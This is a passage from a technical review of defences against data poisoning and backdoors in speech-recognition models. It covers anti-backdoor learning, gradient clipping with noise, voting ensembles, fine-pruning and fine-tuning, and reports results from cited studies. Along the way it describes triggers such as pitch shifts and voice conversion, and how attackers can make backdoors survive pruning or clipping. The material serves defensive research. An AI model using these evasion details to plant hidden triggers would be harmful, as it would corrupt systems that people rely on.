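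The settings may explain these failures more than the use of sound does. Yu and colleagues note that defences often need modification for a new kind of data, and the drop in accuracy from 81% to 28% when a little noise entered the data looks like unstable training. The method did much better in Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*. One of their datasets, ArabicDigits, consists of spoken digits stored as short sequences of measurements, which they treat as general time-series data. On this dataset, the original method reduced the average attack success rate against a 34-layer network from 92.40% to 9.44%, while accuracy on unpoisoned data fell only from 86.24% to 84.95%.

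Jiang and colleagues also built a version without separate stages. They attach a second, smaller classifier to the network's early layers, where it quickly learns simple rules such as the trigger. After each epoch, the 20% of examples whose loss has dropped most steeply go to this second classifier, and the main one trains on the rest. The 1% with the steepest drops return to the main classifier with new labels that the main classifier has assigned. The developer discards the second classifier after training. On ArabicDigits, attack success fell to 6.52%, and accuracy on unpoisoned data was 86.10%, almost the same as with ordinary training. However, the hardest of the three attacks still succeeded 16.89% of the time. On images, fewer than five poisoned examples in the supposedly clean portion noticeably raised attack success.

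Both versions depend on the model learning the trigger before the main task, which may not happen if the model can already do most of that task. *Setting the Trap* (2023) found that pretrained language models learned the main task first and the backdoor later, so the examples with the lowest loss were mostly clean. A developer who adapts a pretrained speech model might have the same problem.

### Limiting how far one recording can move the model

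Gradient clipping makes no attempt to find the poison. It caps the effect that any recording can have on a training step, and random noise then blurs whatever effect is left. Write *gᵢ* for the gradient from recording *i*, ‖*gᵢ*‖ for its length, *B* for the number of recordings in a batch and *C* for the cap. The update is

*ḡᵢ* = *gᵢ* × min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖)

*θ* ← *θ* − (*η*/*B*) × (*ḡ₁* + … + *ḡ_B* + noise)

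where *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the step size. The noise is random, with a typical size proportional to *C*. No clipped gradient is longer than *C*, so one recording can move the weights by at most *ηC/B* in a single step.

Suppose a batch holds 99 clean recordings with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned recording with a gradient of length 20. Clipping with *C* = 1 reduces the poisoned recording's influence on the update from that of 20 clean recordings to that of one. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoned examples tend to have long gradients across a range of attacks.

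Clipping is much less helpful when there are many poisoned recordings. In the attack with 5,407 poisoned recordings, a batch of 100 would contain about six. Each would affect the model no more than a clean recording, but all six would push it towards the same rule, while the clean recordings push it in many different directions.

The same weakness appears in the mathematics of differential privacy, the theory for which researchers developed this training method. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^*ε*, plus a tiny allowance for failure.

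For *k* examples, the factor grows to e^(*kε*). With *ε* = 1, one poisoned clip can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but five clips can make it up to 148 times as likely. With thousands of clips, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

Clipping and noise can help even when the formal guarantee is weak. In tests on images and shopping records, Hong and colleagues found that clipping and noise halved the damage from randomly changed labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. An attacker could still succeed by adding more poisoned examples, but needed more of them than without the defence. For backdoors, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports lower attack success, with some loss of clean accuracy.

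These are older results, and attackers can adapt. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) describes poison designed to survive clipping, whose gradients stand out in direction rather than length. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), an attacker who knew the noise level weakened the defence by adding the same kind of noise while preparing the poison.

### What clipping and noise cost in transcription

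The best evidence on the drawbacks of this defence for speech models comes from *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study of privacy that did not test poisoning. The study used federated learning, in which each user's device trains on that user's own recordings and sends only the weight changes to a central server. The cap on influence therefore applies to a user's whole contribution, not to a single recording.

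The transcription model had about 250 million weights. It trained first on 100 hours of audiobooks, then on about 1,600 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The second stage simulated 34,753 users, with about 1,024 taking part in each of roughly 2,000 rounds.

| Training on Common Voice | Word error rate on the test set |
|---|---|
| None (audiobooks only) | 61.2% |
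| Ordinary central training | 17.8% |
| Federated, clipping without noise | 18.9% |
| Clipping and noise, one cap for the whole model | 31.1% |
| Clipping and noise, equal caps for each layer | 21.2% |
| Clipping and noise, caps adjusted to layer size | 20.4% |
| The same, with about three times as much noise | 23.7% |

Pelikan and colleagues found that clipping alone did almost no harm to the model, even with a cap tens of millions of times smaller than a typical update, because their training algorithm rescales each layer's step afterwards. Most of the harm came from the noise, especially with a single cap for all layers. Some layers have much smaller updates than others, so adding the same amount of noise in every layer overwhelmed the smaller updates. Giving each layer its own cap removed most of the damage.

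At the lower noise level, 34,753 users are far too few for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Pelikan and colleagues calculate that about 70 million users, with some 200,000 in each round, would bring *ε* down to 7.2, assuming that accuracy stayed the same. An *ε* of 7.2 may be acceptable for privacy, but as a guarantee against poisoning it would allow a single malicious user to make a bad outcome about 1,300 (e^7.2) times as likely. A developer would need to test the trained model against real attacks to learn whether the noise provided any useful protection.

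### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the recordings, for example with added noise or echo, or at a different speed. Developers already do this to help models work with real rooms and microphones. It could also weaken a backdoor by changing or cutting off the trigger in some of the poisoned copies, making the link between trigger and label less reliable.

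*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes image research in which strong data augmentation defended against poisoning and backdoors without making the model less accurate. Li, Koren and colleagues trained their undefended models without augmentation because it hinders backdoors, but used it with all the defences they tested. Some of the improvement they report may therefore be due to augmentation.

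Augmentation could also strengthen a backdoor in a speech model, because a model trained on the trigger with many kinds of noise and echo may learn to recognise it in all of them. The noise experiment by Yu and colleagues is a partial test of this, because the noise was added before the triggers and so never distorted them as a defender's augmentation would. With noise in a quarter of the recordings and no other defence, all four attacks still succeeded more than 91% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 1 to 2.5 points lower.

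Adversarial training is a more demanding kind of augmentation. For each recording *x* with label *y*, the computer searches for the small change *d* that most increases the loss, and then trains the model to give the changed recording the same label:

minimise the average of max ℓ(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *r*

Here, *f* is the model, ℓ is the loss and *r* is the largest change allowed. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. This training is meant to stop attackers from fooling a finished model with tiny, carefully chosen changes to its input.

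Adversarial training doesn't by itself protect against poisoned labels, because it assumes that *y* is correct. If an attacker adds a clap to a recording of "bed" and labels it "left", adversarial training teaches the model to answer "left" for that recording and for everything close to it, which reinforces the backdoor. The clap is probably also a much larger change than *r* allows, so the search won't remove it. A 2020 study of image models by Weng, Lee and Wu, which Li, Koren and colleagues cite, found that making a model more robust to small input changes made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

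Adversarial training is more likely to work against correct-label poisoning that relies on very small changes to the sound, because the training's search can disrupt changes of that size. Defenders can also adapt the method by creating poisoned examples during training and teaching the model to resist them, as in image research cited in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022). This differs from standard adversarial training, and it prepares the model best for the kinds of poison the defender thought to create.

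### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition voting is the only one of these methods with a simple guarantee that holds up to a certain number of poisoned recordings. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on each new recording. Each poisoned recording is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model.

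Suppose the winning answer gets *a* votes and the runner-up gets *b*. The worst thing a corrupted model can do is switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *m* switches, the score is *a* − *m* to *b* + *m*, so the winner stays ahead as long as

*m* < (*a* − *b*)/2

With 50 models, a recording of "stop" might get 34 votes for "stop", 10 for "go" and 6 for other words. Eleven corrupted models could change the vote to 23 for "stop" and 21 for "go", and "stop" would still win. A twelfth would tie the vote at 22 each. The answer is therefore safe against 11 added poisoned clips, whatever trigger or labels the attacker uses.

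The developer must split the data so that adding a clip doesn't move other clips to different parts, or one poisoned clip could affect many models. Developers commonly do this by computing each clip's part from its contents. But if an attacker alters an existing clip, it may then move to another part, so that one model loses a clean clip and another gains a poisoned one. If each altered clip changes two models in this way, the 34-to-10 vote is safe against only five altered clips.

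The guarantee also means only that the poison doesn't change the answer. If a loud clap makes "stop" hard to hear, the models may get it wrong even with clean training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) studies guarantees that cover both poisoned training data and changes to the input at run time. Its experiments use partition voting, clipping and noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, not speech.

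These guarantees cover far fewer poisoned clips than researchers usually use when testing attacks on speech models. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models is safe against only 24 added clips. If 5,407 poisoned clips were spread evenly over the 50 parts, every model would train on about 108 of them, and all 50 might vote for the attacker's word. A guarantee against that many clips would require at least 10,815 models in complete agreement, each trained on about eight clips. Voting makes more sense against an attacker who can add only a few clips.

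Running 50 models takes 50 times as much computing per query as running one. With the network that Thebaud and colleagues used, which has about 24 million weights, the device or server would have to store 1.2 billion weights. Training takes less computing than the number of models suggests, because each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, but having less data also makes the models less accurate. Each would have about 1,700 clips, including around 60 of "up" and 13 of silence.

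PATE, a privacy method that *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* also tested against backdoors, avoids running several models for each query. Models trained on separate parts of the training data vote on the labels of a new set of recordings, with some noise added to the votes. The developer then trains a single model on the labelled recordings, and only that model has to run afterwards. However, the developer needs extra recordings that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

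Voting is also harder to use for transcription. Fifty models can easily output the same command from a set of 12, but they may transcribe a long sentence in many slightly different ways, so no version would win by a large margin.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks on speech models don't use a trigger, so anti-backdoor learning has no trigger-based shortcut to isolate. *VenoMave* (2020) made speech recognisers misrecognise recordings that the attacker chose in advance but did not need to alter. The attack worked on Speech Commands and on TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits, and used a model of human hearing to hide its changes to the training audio. WaveFuzz, a method for protecting people's voices from unwanted use in training, subtly changes correctly labelled recordings so that a model trained on them performs worse.

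*VenoMave* points out that filters need access to the training data, which the developer doesn't have in federated learning. Clipping still works there because the server can cap each user's update without access to the recordings. Partition voting also applies, since its guarantee doesn't depend on the type of poison, but WaveFuzz-style attacks on a whole dataset would probably involve too many recordings for the guarantee to hold.

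SyntheticPop attacks VoicePop, a liveness detector meant to distinguish a live speaker from a recording or a synthetic voice. VoicePop checks for the small bursts of breath people make when pronouncing sounds such as "p" and "b". The attacker adds a low hum to fake recordings and labels them as genuine, so the detector learns the wrong pattern. In *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) compared this attack with simple label changes and with a stealthier attack that uses synthetic speech. Each attack poisoned 20% of the training data.

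| Training data | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 37.52% |
| Labels changed | 37.21% |
| SyntheticPop | 14.01% |
| Synthetic speech with added bursts | 25.66% |

Jamdar and Belman suggest that the detector resisted the changed labels because of regularisation, a standard part of its training that discourages it from fitting every example too closely. That would be a free defence against one kind of triggerless poisoning, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A coin flip gets 50% on a question with two possible answers, so the unpoisoned detector was already worse than guessing and had little useful knowledge for the wrong labels to damage. (It scored 69.29% when trained on the full dataset, but the poisoning tests used a smaller, balanced set.)

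The hum in SyntheticPop has a fixed low frequency, so basic inspection of the audio can reveal it. For the stealthier attack, Jamdar and Belman recommend adversarial training with poisoned samples, checks for unusual frequency patterns, better records of where the data came from, and a wider range of acoustic features. They leave testing these defences to future work.

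## Pruning neurons from a trained speech model

A developer who has only the finished model can't filter its training data or change how it was trained, but can still prune it by setting some of its neurons to zero. Pruning can work if the backdoor depends on parts of the network that the model doesn't need for processing ordinary speech.

Most of this research concerns convolutional networks, which treat a plot of the sound's frequencies over time as an image. Each layer slides a set of small pattern detectors, called filters, across its input. Each filter's output is called a channel, and its values are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. In these networks, "pruning a neuron" usually means removing a whole channel.

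### Fine-pruning step by step

The standard method comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network can only learn a backdoor on top of its normal task if it has spare capacity. The backdoor should therefore sit in neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Their defence looks for these neurons and removes them:

1. Run clean recordings through the model and record the average activation (output) of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
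2. Rank the channels from the quietest to the most active.
3. Set the quietest channel to zero and measure clean accuracy again.
4. Continue with the next quietest until clean accuracy has fallen to a set limit, for instance four percentage points below where it started.
5. Fine-tune what remains by training it briefly on clean recordings.

In an invented example, the last convolutional layer of a spoken-command model has eight channels, A to H. Before pruning, the model has a clean accuracy of 95.0% and an attack success rate of 98%. The defender will accept a drop in clean accuracy to 91%.

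| Channel removed | Average activation, clean speech | Average activation, triggered speech | Clean accuracy after removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% | 98% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 95.0% | 98% |
| C | 0.03 | 2.10 | 94.8% | 55% |
| D | 0.05 | 1.70 | 94.5% | 6% |
| E | 0.40 | 0.45 | 92.0% | 5% |
| F | 0.90 | 0.80 | 84.0% | 4% |
| G | 1.30 | 1.20 | not tried | not tried |
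| H | 1.60 | 1.50 | not tried | not tried |

Removing F would break the limit, so the defender puts it back and also keeps G and H. Fine-tuning then raises clean accuracy from 92.0% to perhaps 94.4%.

Liu and colleagues observed the same three phases in their experiments. Pruning first removes channels that do nothing for either task, like A and B. It then removes channels that respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs, like C and D, and the backdoor stops working. After that, it starts to remove channels that the normal task needs.

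A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't see the two columns about triggered speech. They don't know that the backdoor is gone after D, so they carry on to E, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and achieves almost nothing. They also wouldn't know whether the backdoor was still there when they reached the limit.

Fine-tuning without pruning would probably leave this backdoor in place. Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the model's answers on the training recordings, and C and D barely respond to clean speech.

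### The results from 2018

Liu and colleagues tested the method on face recognition, traffic signs and spoken digits. For the speech test, they trained AlexNet, an image network, on 3,000 recordings of the digits zero to nine. The attacker added 300 recordings that contained a noise pattern and were labelled as the next digit up, so that the model classified a "three" with the noise as a "four".

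| Defence, spoken digits | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 77% |
| Pruning alone | about 95% | 13% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 98.8% | 2% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for the face-recognition backdoor, which was triggered by a pair of sunglasses. On traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the rate fell from 99% to 29%. Attack success dropped sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels.

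The method also needed little computation. Measuring activations only requires running the model, and fine-tuning finished within minutes on powerful graphics cards, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days. A pruned model is no slower than the original, and engineers had already been pruning networks for years to reduce the computation needed to run them.

These results made fine-pruning a standard comparison for later research, but the speech test was easy. The model had ten words to learn, and the trigger was a noise added to the speech. All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, so inactive neurons were clearly defined. Liu and colleagues said they couldn't be sure the defence would work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks common in speech and language processing.

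### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls training can defeat pruning. The attacker makes the network use the same small set of neurons for clean and triggered inputs, leaving the rest idle as decoys. Pruning then removes the decoys, which leaves both the clean accuracy and the backdoor intact. On spoken digits, reducing the attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by four points for the ordinary attack and by 55 points for this one.

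Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, because further training on clean speech changes the neurons that respond to it. In face recognition, fine-tuning alone brought attack success to zero. In spoken-digit recognition, it only reduced attack success from 78% to 52%, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero with a clean accuracy of 98.6%. Liu and colleagues scored each defence by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy. In the speech test, fine-pruning scored at least 0.968 against either attack and fine-tuning at most 0.555, so fine-pruning is the better choice against both.

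This attacker, though, had prepared only for pruning, not for the fine-tuning that followed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find weights whose backdoor survives both, and that they can't guarantee otherwise. As a stronger defence, they suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the model had learned, so the developer would be training it from scratch.

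### Four kinds of neuron

The decoy attack requires control over training, but in speech models, clean and backdoor behaviour seem to end up in the same neurons even when the attacker only poisons the data. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), describes this overlap using two measures from image research, both of which compare the model's loss before and after setting one neuron to zero.

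As before, *F* is the model, *x* a clean recording with label *y*, *G(x)* the same recording with the trigger, *t* the attacker's chosen answer and ℓ the loss. Write *F*₋ⱼ for the model without neuron *j*. Then, averaging over a set of clean recordings:

clean loss change of *j* = average of [ℓ(*F*₋ⱼ(*x*), *y*) − ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*)]

backdoor loss change of *j* = average of [ℓ(*F*₋ⱼ(*G(x)*), *t*) − ℓ(*F*(*G(x)*), *t*)]

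A positive clean loss change means that the model recognises speech less well without the neuron. A positive backdoor loss change means that the backdoor works less well without it. The signs of the two numbers give four kinds of neuron:

| Kind | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Positive | Negative | Harms recognition and may strengthen the backdoor |
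| Backdoored | Negative | Positive | Weakens the backdoor at no cost |
| Hybrid | Positive | Positive | Weakens the backdoor and harms recognition |
| Redundant | Negative | Negative | Harms neither |

Suppose that removing channel C from the invented model changes the average loss on clean speech from 0.20 to 0.19, and the average loss for the attacker's word on triggered speech from 0.05 to 0.85. Its clean loss change is −0.01 and its backdoor loss change is 0.80, so C is a backdoored neuron and the defender should remove it. If removing channel G changes the clean loss from 0.20 to 0.95 and the backdoor loss from 0.05 to 1.25, then G is a hybrid neuron, because removing it damages both the recognition of clean speech and the backdoor.

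Fine-pruning works well when the backdoor is in backdoored neurons but badly when it is in hybrid ones. If the trigger is a raised pitch instead of an added noise, the network may already have channels, say F and G, that respond to pitch because they help it tell voices and vowels apart. The backdoor can use those channels. Pruning A to E would then leave the attack success rate at 98%, and removing F and G as well would ruin the model.

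The classification is a research tool that a defender can't use directly, because calculating the change in backdoor loss requires the trigger. Fine-pruning has to rely instead on average activation, which is only a rough guide to what a neuron contributes. The classification can also mislead when two neurons do the same job. Removing either one alone changes the loss very little, so both can look unimportant even though the model needs one of them. Because the boundary between kinds is a loss change of exactly zero, a tiny chance difference in loss can move a neuron from one kind to another.

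### Fine-pruning on spoken commands

Zhou and colleagues tested fine-pruning on Speech Commands, using ten words in most experiments and 30 in the rest. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data to make the model output "up", and the defender had 5% of the clean training data. The seven triggers included an ultrasonic tone, everyday sounds, a guitar effect and a block painted onto the spectrogram. The researchers did not test every network against every trigger, so each average below covers two to five attacks.

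| Network | Words | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 10 | 91.72% → 25.04% | 94.54% → 31.62% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 10 | 94.85% → 79.57% | 94.78% → 70.85% |
| Small convolutional network | 10 | 99.62% → 65.03% | 90.58% → 63.24% |
| KWT (transformer) | 10 | 96.02% → 20.18% | 91.32% → 71.51% |
| EAT (convolutional and transformer) | 10 | 99.54% → 0.00% | 95.48% → 10.03% |
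| ResNet | 30 | 88.02% → 43.60% | 88.47% → 47.60% |
| LSTM | 30 | 89.31% → 73.99% | 90.35% → 73.11% |

None of these models would be fit for use. Even the best average clean accuracy after the defence, 73.11%, means the model gets more than a quarter of ordinary commands wrong.

Attack success on EAT was 0%, but clean accuracy was 10%, which is chance level for ten words, so the model was useless. Random guessing would still produce the target word, "up", about a tenth of the time. A rate of exactly zero suggests that the model gave the same answer to every input, and that this answer was a word other than "up". If it had always output "up", attack success would have been 100% and the model would have been just as useless.

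Something similar may explain an odd result for ResNet with ten words. Fine-pruning raised the success rate of one attack, FlowMur, from 62.59% to 86.23%, while clean accuracy fell to 29.63%. The damaged model may simply have predicted "up" too often, or pruning may have removed clean neurons that had been suppressing the backdoor.

The backdoors in the LSTM mostly survived pruning. With the ultrasonic trigger and ten words, clean accuracy fell from 94.37% to 51.42%, while attack success fell only from 100% to 97.21%. The 2018 experiments did not include this kind of network. An LSTM neuron's output can be negative or positive, so a neuron with large outputs of both signs can have an average close to zero. Ranking neurons by average activation could therefore select some of the most active ones for removal.

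These tests may have been unfair to fine-pruning. A defender who followed the original procedure and stopped after losing four points of accuracy would not have ended up with a model at 32%. Fine-tuning without pruning kept ResNet above 90% on the same clean data, so the pruning must have caused the damage. A stricter limit on pruning would have preserved clean accuracy, but other experiments suggest that the backdoor would also have survived. Zhou and colleagues propose gradually weakening the suspect neurons during fine-tuning instead of deleting them.

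### Triggers that change the whole voice

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, tested pruning and fine-tuning separately on two triggers that now appear in many experiments. PBSM raises the pitch of the recording and hides a short, high-pitched sound in it. VSVC converts the recording to another person's voice. Both backdoors were in a ResNet-18 trained on ten spoken commands with 1% of the data poisoned. PBSM worked 95.78% of the time and VSVC worked 97.57% of the time.

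As Cai and colleagues pruned more neurons, attack success and accuracy on clean recordings fell by almost the same amount. No stopping point would have removed the backdoor and left a usable model. They attribute this to the triggers, which alter the whole recording in a complex way, so that the backdoor and normal recognition share neurons.

Fine-tuning on 10% of the clean training data, at most about 2,400 one-second clips, also steadily reduced attack success, but both backdoors still worked more than 45% of the time when fine-tuning ended.

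Cai and colleagues didn't combine pruning with fine-tuning, and the combination seems to work better. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on KWT, full fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 17.17% for PBSM and 23.18% for VSVC, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points in each case.

Several later attacks on speech models have shown the same pattern. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), which describes an attack that poisons speech classifiers without changing any labels, reports that pruning lowers attack success and clean accuracy together. Against *GDBack* (2026), which attacks speaker identification by very slightly delaying some frequencies of the voice, pruning suppressed the backdoor only with a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. Pretrained transcription models seem no easier to repair. When Yun and colleagues pruned one heavily enough to weaken its backdoor, its word error rate on clean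 speech doubled.

These papers all present new attacks, so their authors have an interest in showing that the attacks survive the defence, and they don't always test its strongest version. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used faster or slower speech as a trigger for speaker recognition. The researchers found that removing up to 40% of the neurons in the last layer made little difference, and that removing many more harmed clean accuracy. But they chose the neurons at random, so the experiment is weak evidence about methods that select neurons by their activation.

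*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to testing the original rule, though on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and without speech data. The experimenters removed the least active neurons first and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by four points, but they left out the fine-tuning. Attack success didn't change in three combinations of dataset and network. The largest average drop was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it may have been due to chance.

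Pruning failed against the attack in *Temporal Poisoning*, and the paper attributes this to the attack's use of correctly labelled examples. The network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples of the target class, so there are no dormant neurons to remove.

### Light pruning across many layers

Pruning did somewhat better against emotional triggers. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that make speaker-identification models misidentify a speaker who sounds, for example, sad or surprised. The recordings came from ten English and ten Mandarin speakers who acted out five emotions. For the pruning tests, the team poisoned 10% of the training data.

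Schoof and colleagues found in early trials that pruning only the last convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues had done, often had little effect. So they pruned up to half of the convolutional layers, working backwards from the last, and removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons in each. They didn't fine-tune the models afterwards.

Pruning many layers lightly worked best. Schoof (2024), in a longer thesis also called *EmoBack*, reports that removing 10% or 20% of the neurons in half the layers substantially reduced attack success in six of twelve combinations of network, emotion and language, while clean accuracy stayed high. The largest drop was 41.4 percentage points, for an English model with surprise as the trigger. Before pruning, emotional triggers worked on that type of network 82% to 95% of the time, so even this backdoor would still have worked about half the time.

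A surprised voice was the easiest trigger to remove by pruning. When the trigger was a neutral or sad voice, pruning often reduced clean accuracy faster than attack success, and in one ResNet model it hardly reduced attack success at all. Schoof suspects that a surprised voice, with its sudden changes, activates a few specific neurons, while a neutral or sad voice activates the network more evenly. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

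Pruning sometimes made the attack stronger. In one type of network trained on English speech, when the defender pruned only the last few layers, attack success rose for all three emotions as more neurons were removed. Schoof attributes this to the loss of neurons that recognise speakers, which left the trigger's neurons with less competition. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the removed neurons would be clean neurons with a negative backdoor loss change.

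A defender could copy the setting that worked in half of the cases, since it doesn't depend on knowing the trigger. But they wouldn't know whether it had worked on their own model, because clean accuracy stays high whether or not the backdoor has weakened.

### Cleaning the speech before pruning

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Towards Robust Speech Models*, with attack success below 1.5% in most scenarios and a clean accuracy of 99.4%. In their method, a network called ComplexMTASS first separates speech from background noise in the defender's recordings, which may contain the trigger. The defender then uses the cleaned recordings to choose which neurons to prune, and fine-tunes the pruned model.

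The first step addresses a weakness of fine-pruning. If the trigger is present in the supposedly clean recordings, the backdoor's neurons will be active and so will not be pruned.

The labels 0 to 9 in Sun and colleagues' experiment stand for speakers, not words, although the paper describes the task as speech recognition. The researchers took 4,000 clips from AISHELL, a collection of Mandarin speech, cut them to three seconds and trained a small convolutional network to tell the speakers apart. Choosing among ten voices is far easier than transcribing Mandarin, so the 99.4% figure is not evidence about transcription.

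The table below gives attack success rates with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Defence | Aeroplane noise | PBSM (pitch) | VSVC (voice conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71% | 88.29% | 88.29% |
| Fine-pruning alone | 38.14% | 79.43% | 80.86% |
| Speech enhancement without pruning | 11.71% | 24.86% | 34.86% |
| Speech enhancement with pruning | 1.43% | 22.57% | 26.86% |

The headline attack success rate is for aeroplane noise. Rates were even lower for birdsong and a buzzer, and 2.14% for a train. With the pitch and voice-conversion triggers, more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded despite the full method. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the data instead of 1%, voice-conversion attacks succeeded 58.86% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 84.57%.

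In these tests, gentle fine-pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by no more than two points with any trigger, but the pitch and voice-conversion backdoors still worked about 80% of the time. Harder pruning in Zhou and colleagues' earlier tests destroyed the model.

Most of the improvement came from speech enhancement. Adding the pruning stage lowered attack success by another ten percentage points for aeroplane noise, eight for voice conversion and two for pitch. Varying the share of neurons removed from 20% to 60% changed attack success by less than two points. The reported percentages differ in steps of about 0.29, which suggests a test set of around 350 recordings, so some of these differences represent only a few recordings.

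Enhancement probably did so well against aeroplane noise because the added network learns to remove background noise of that kind. Sun and colleagues trained it on 919 noise files mixed with 30 speech recordings. A converted voice has no background noise to remove. The network may have distorted the voice enough to disturb the trigger, but the experiment can't confirm this.

The results for the two voice-changing triggers are also hard to interpret in speaker identification. After the full defence, the model matched only 12.29% of the voice-converted recordings to the original speaker. An untampered model might do no better, because these recordings now sound like someone else. It might even assign some of them to the attacker's chosen speaker by mistake. Without an untampered model as a control, we can't tell how much of the remaining 26.86% attack success rate is due to the backdoor.

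A developer using this defence would have to train a second network and supply it with examples of the noises to expect. In practice they would also have to decide when to stop pruning by watching clean accuracy, as in the original method. Sun and colleagues prune until attack success falls below a threshold, but they also assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label, and a defender cannot measure attack success without knowing both.

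## Fine-tuning a trained model to remove a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean recordings adjusts the model's weights without removing any neurons. Pruning does remove neurons, which ruins the model when the backdoor shares them with ordinary speech recognition. Fine-tuning usually does little harm to accuracy on clean speech, but it often leaves the backdoor mostly intact.

### Why clean speech can leave a backdoor intact

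Neural networks tend to lose abilities that their training no longer exercises, so defenders fine-tune a model on clean speech in the hope that it will lose its backdoor. But this fine-tuning hardly affects a backdoor in quiet channels, such as C and D in the pruning example.

A calculation shows how small the effect is. Suppose that each channel in that invented model feeds directly into the score for each word. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, and for the weight that connects channel C to the attacker's word,

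gradient = (activation of C) × (model's probability for the attacker's word − correct probability)

The correct probability for the attacker's word is 1 if the recording contains it and 0 if it doesn't. On clean recordings of other words, C has an average activation of 0.03. If the model gives the attacker's word a probability of 2%, the gradient is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. For a triggered recording with its correct label, the gradient would be about 2.10 × 0.98 = 2.06, more than 3,000 times as large. The defender has no such recordings, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weight.

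Hybrid neurons, which serve both the normal task and the backdoor, respond to clean speech. But their weights already suit it, so fine-tuning on clean recordings changes them little.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) derives a general condition for removing a backdoor completely, which is that the repair training must align with the backdoor task and be independent of the normal one. Plain fine-tuning continues training on the normal task, so nothing directs it at the backdoor.

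### How plain fine-tuning performs

*Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zhou and colleagues) tested plain fine-tuning on a ResNet that recognises ten spoken commands. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, roughly 1,000 clips. After fine-tuning, a backdoor triggered by a block painted onto the spectrogram still worked 99.38% of the time, and one triggered by an ultrasonic tone worked 100% of the time. The success rate of a backdoor triggered by a guitar effect fell from 97.42% to 72.19%. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% in all three cases.

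The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the task. *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used voice conversion as the trigger for backdoors in command recognition and speaker recognition. With 1% of the training data poisoned, both backdoors worked at least 99% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean data halved the attack's success against VGG19, a command-recognition network, but had only a minor effect on RawNet3, a speaker-recognition network, even after 20 epochs.

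Ye and colleagues suggest that a speaker-recognition model associates the fake voice with the target label especially strongly because it is trained to learn voices. A command recogniser works best when it ignores the voice, so further training on clean commands probably weakens the backdoor. Genuine recordings of the person whose voice the attacker had copied never activated the backdoor in RawNet3, so adding them to the clean data might not have helped remove it.

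*GDBack*, whose trigger slightly delays some frequencies of the voice, had a similar result in speaker identification. Its backdoor worked 99.70% of the time on LibriSpeech and 94.66% on VoxCeleb, and fine-tuning for 50 epochs on 5% of the clean data barely changed either rate.

Command recognisers again lost more of the backdoor in *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), where the trigger is a short stretch of speech in another person's voice. But after fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 45% of the time on both networks tested. The correct-label attack in *DRL-CLBA* also weakened gradually, while clean accuracy stayed above 92%. Most of these figures come from papers that present new attacks, and a defender who trained for longer or in larger steps might do better.

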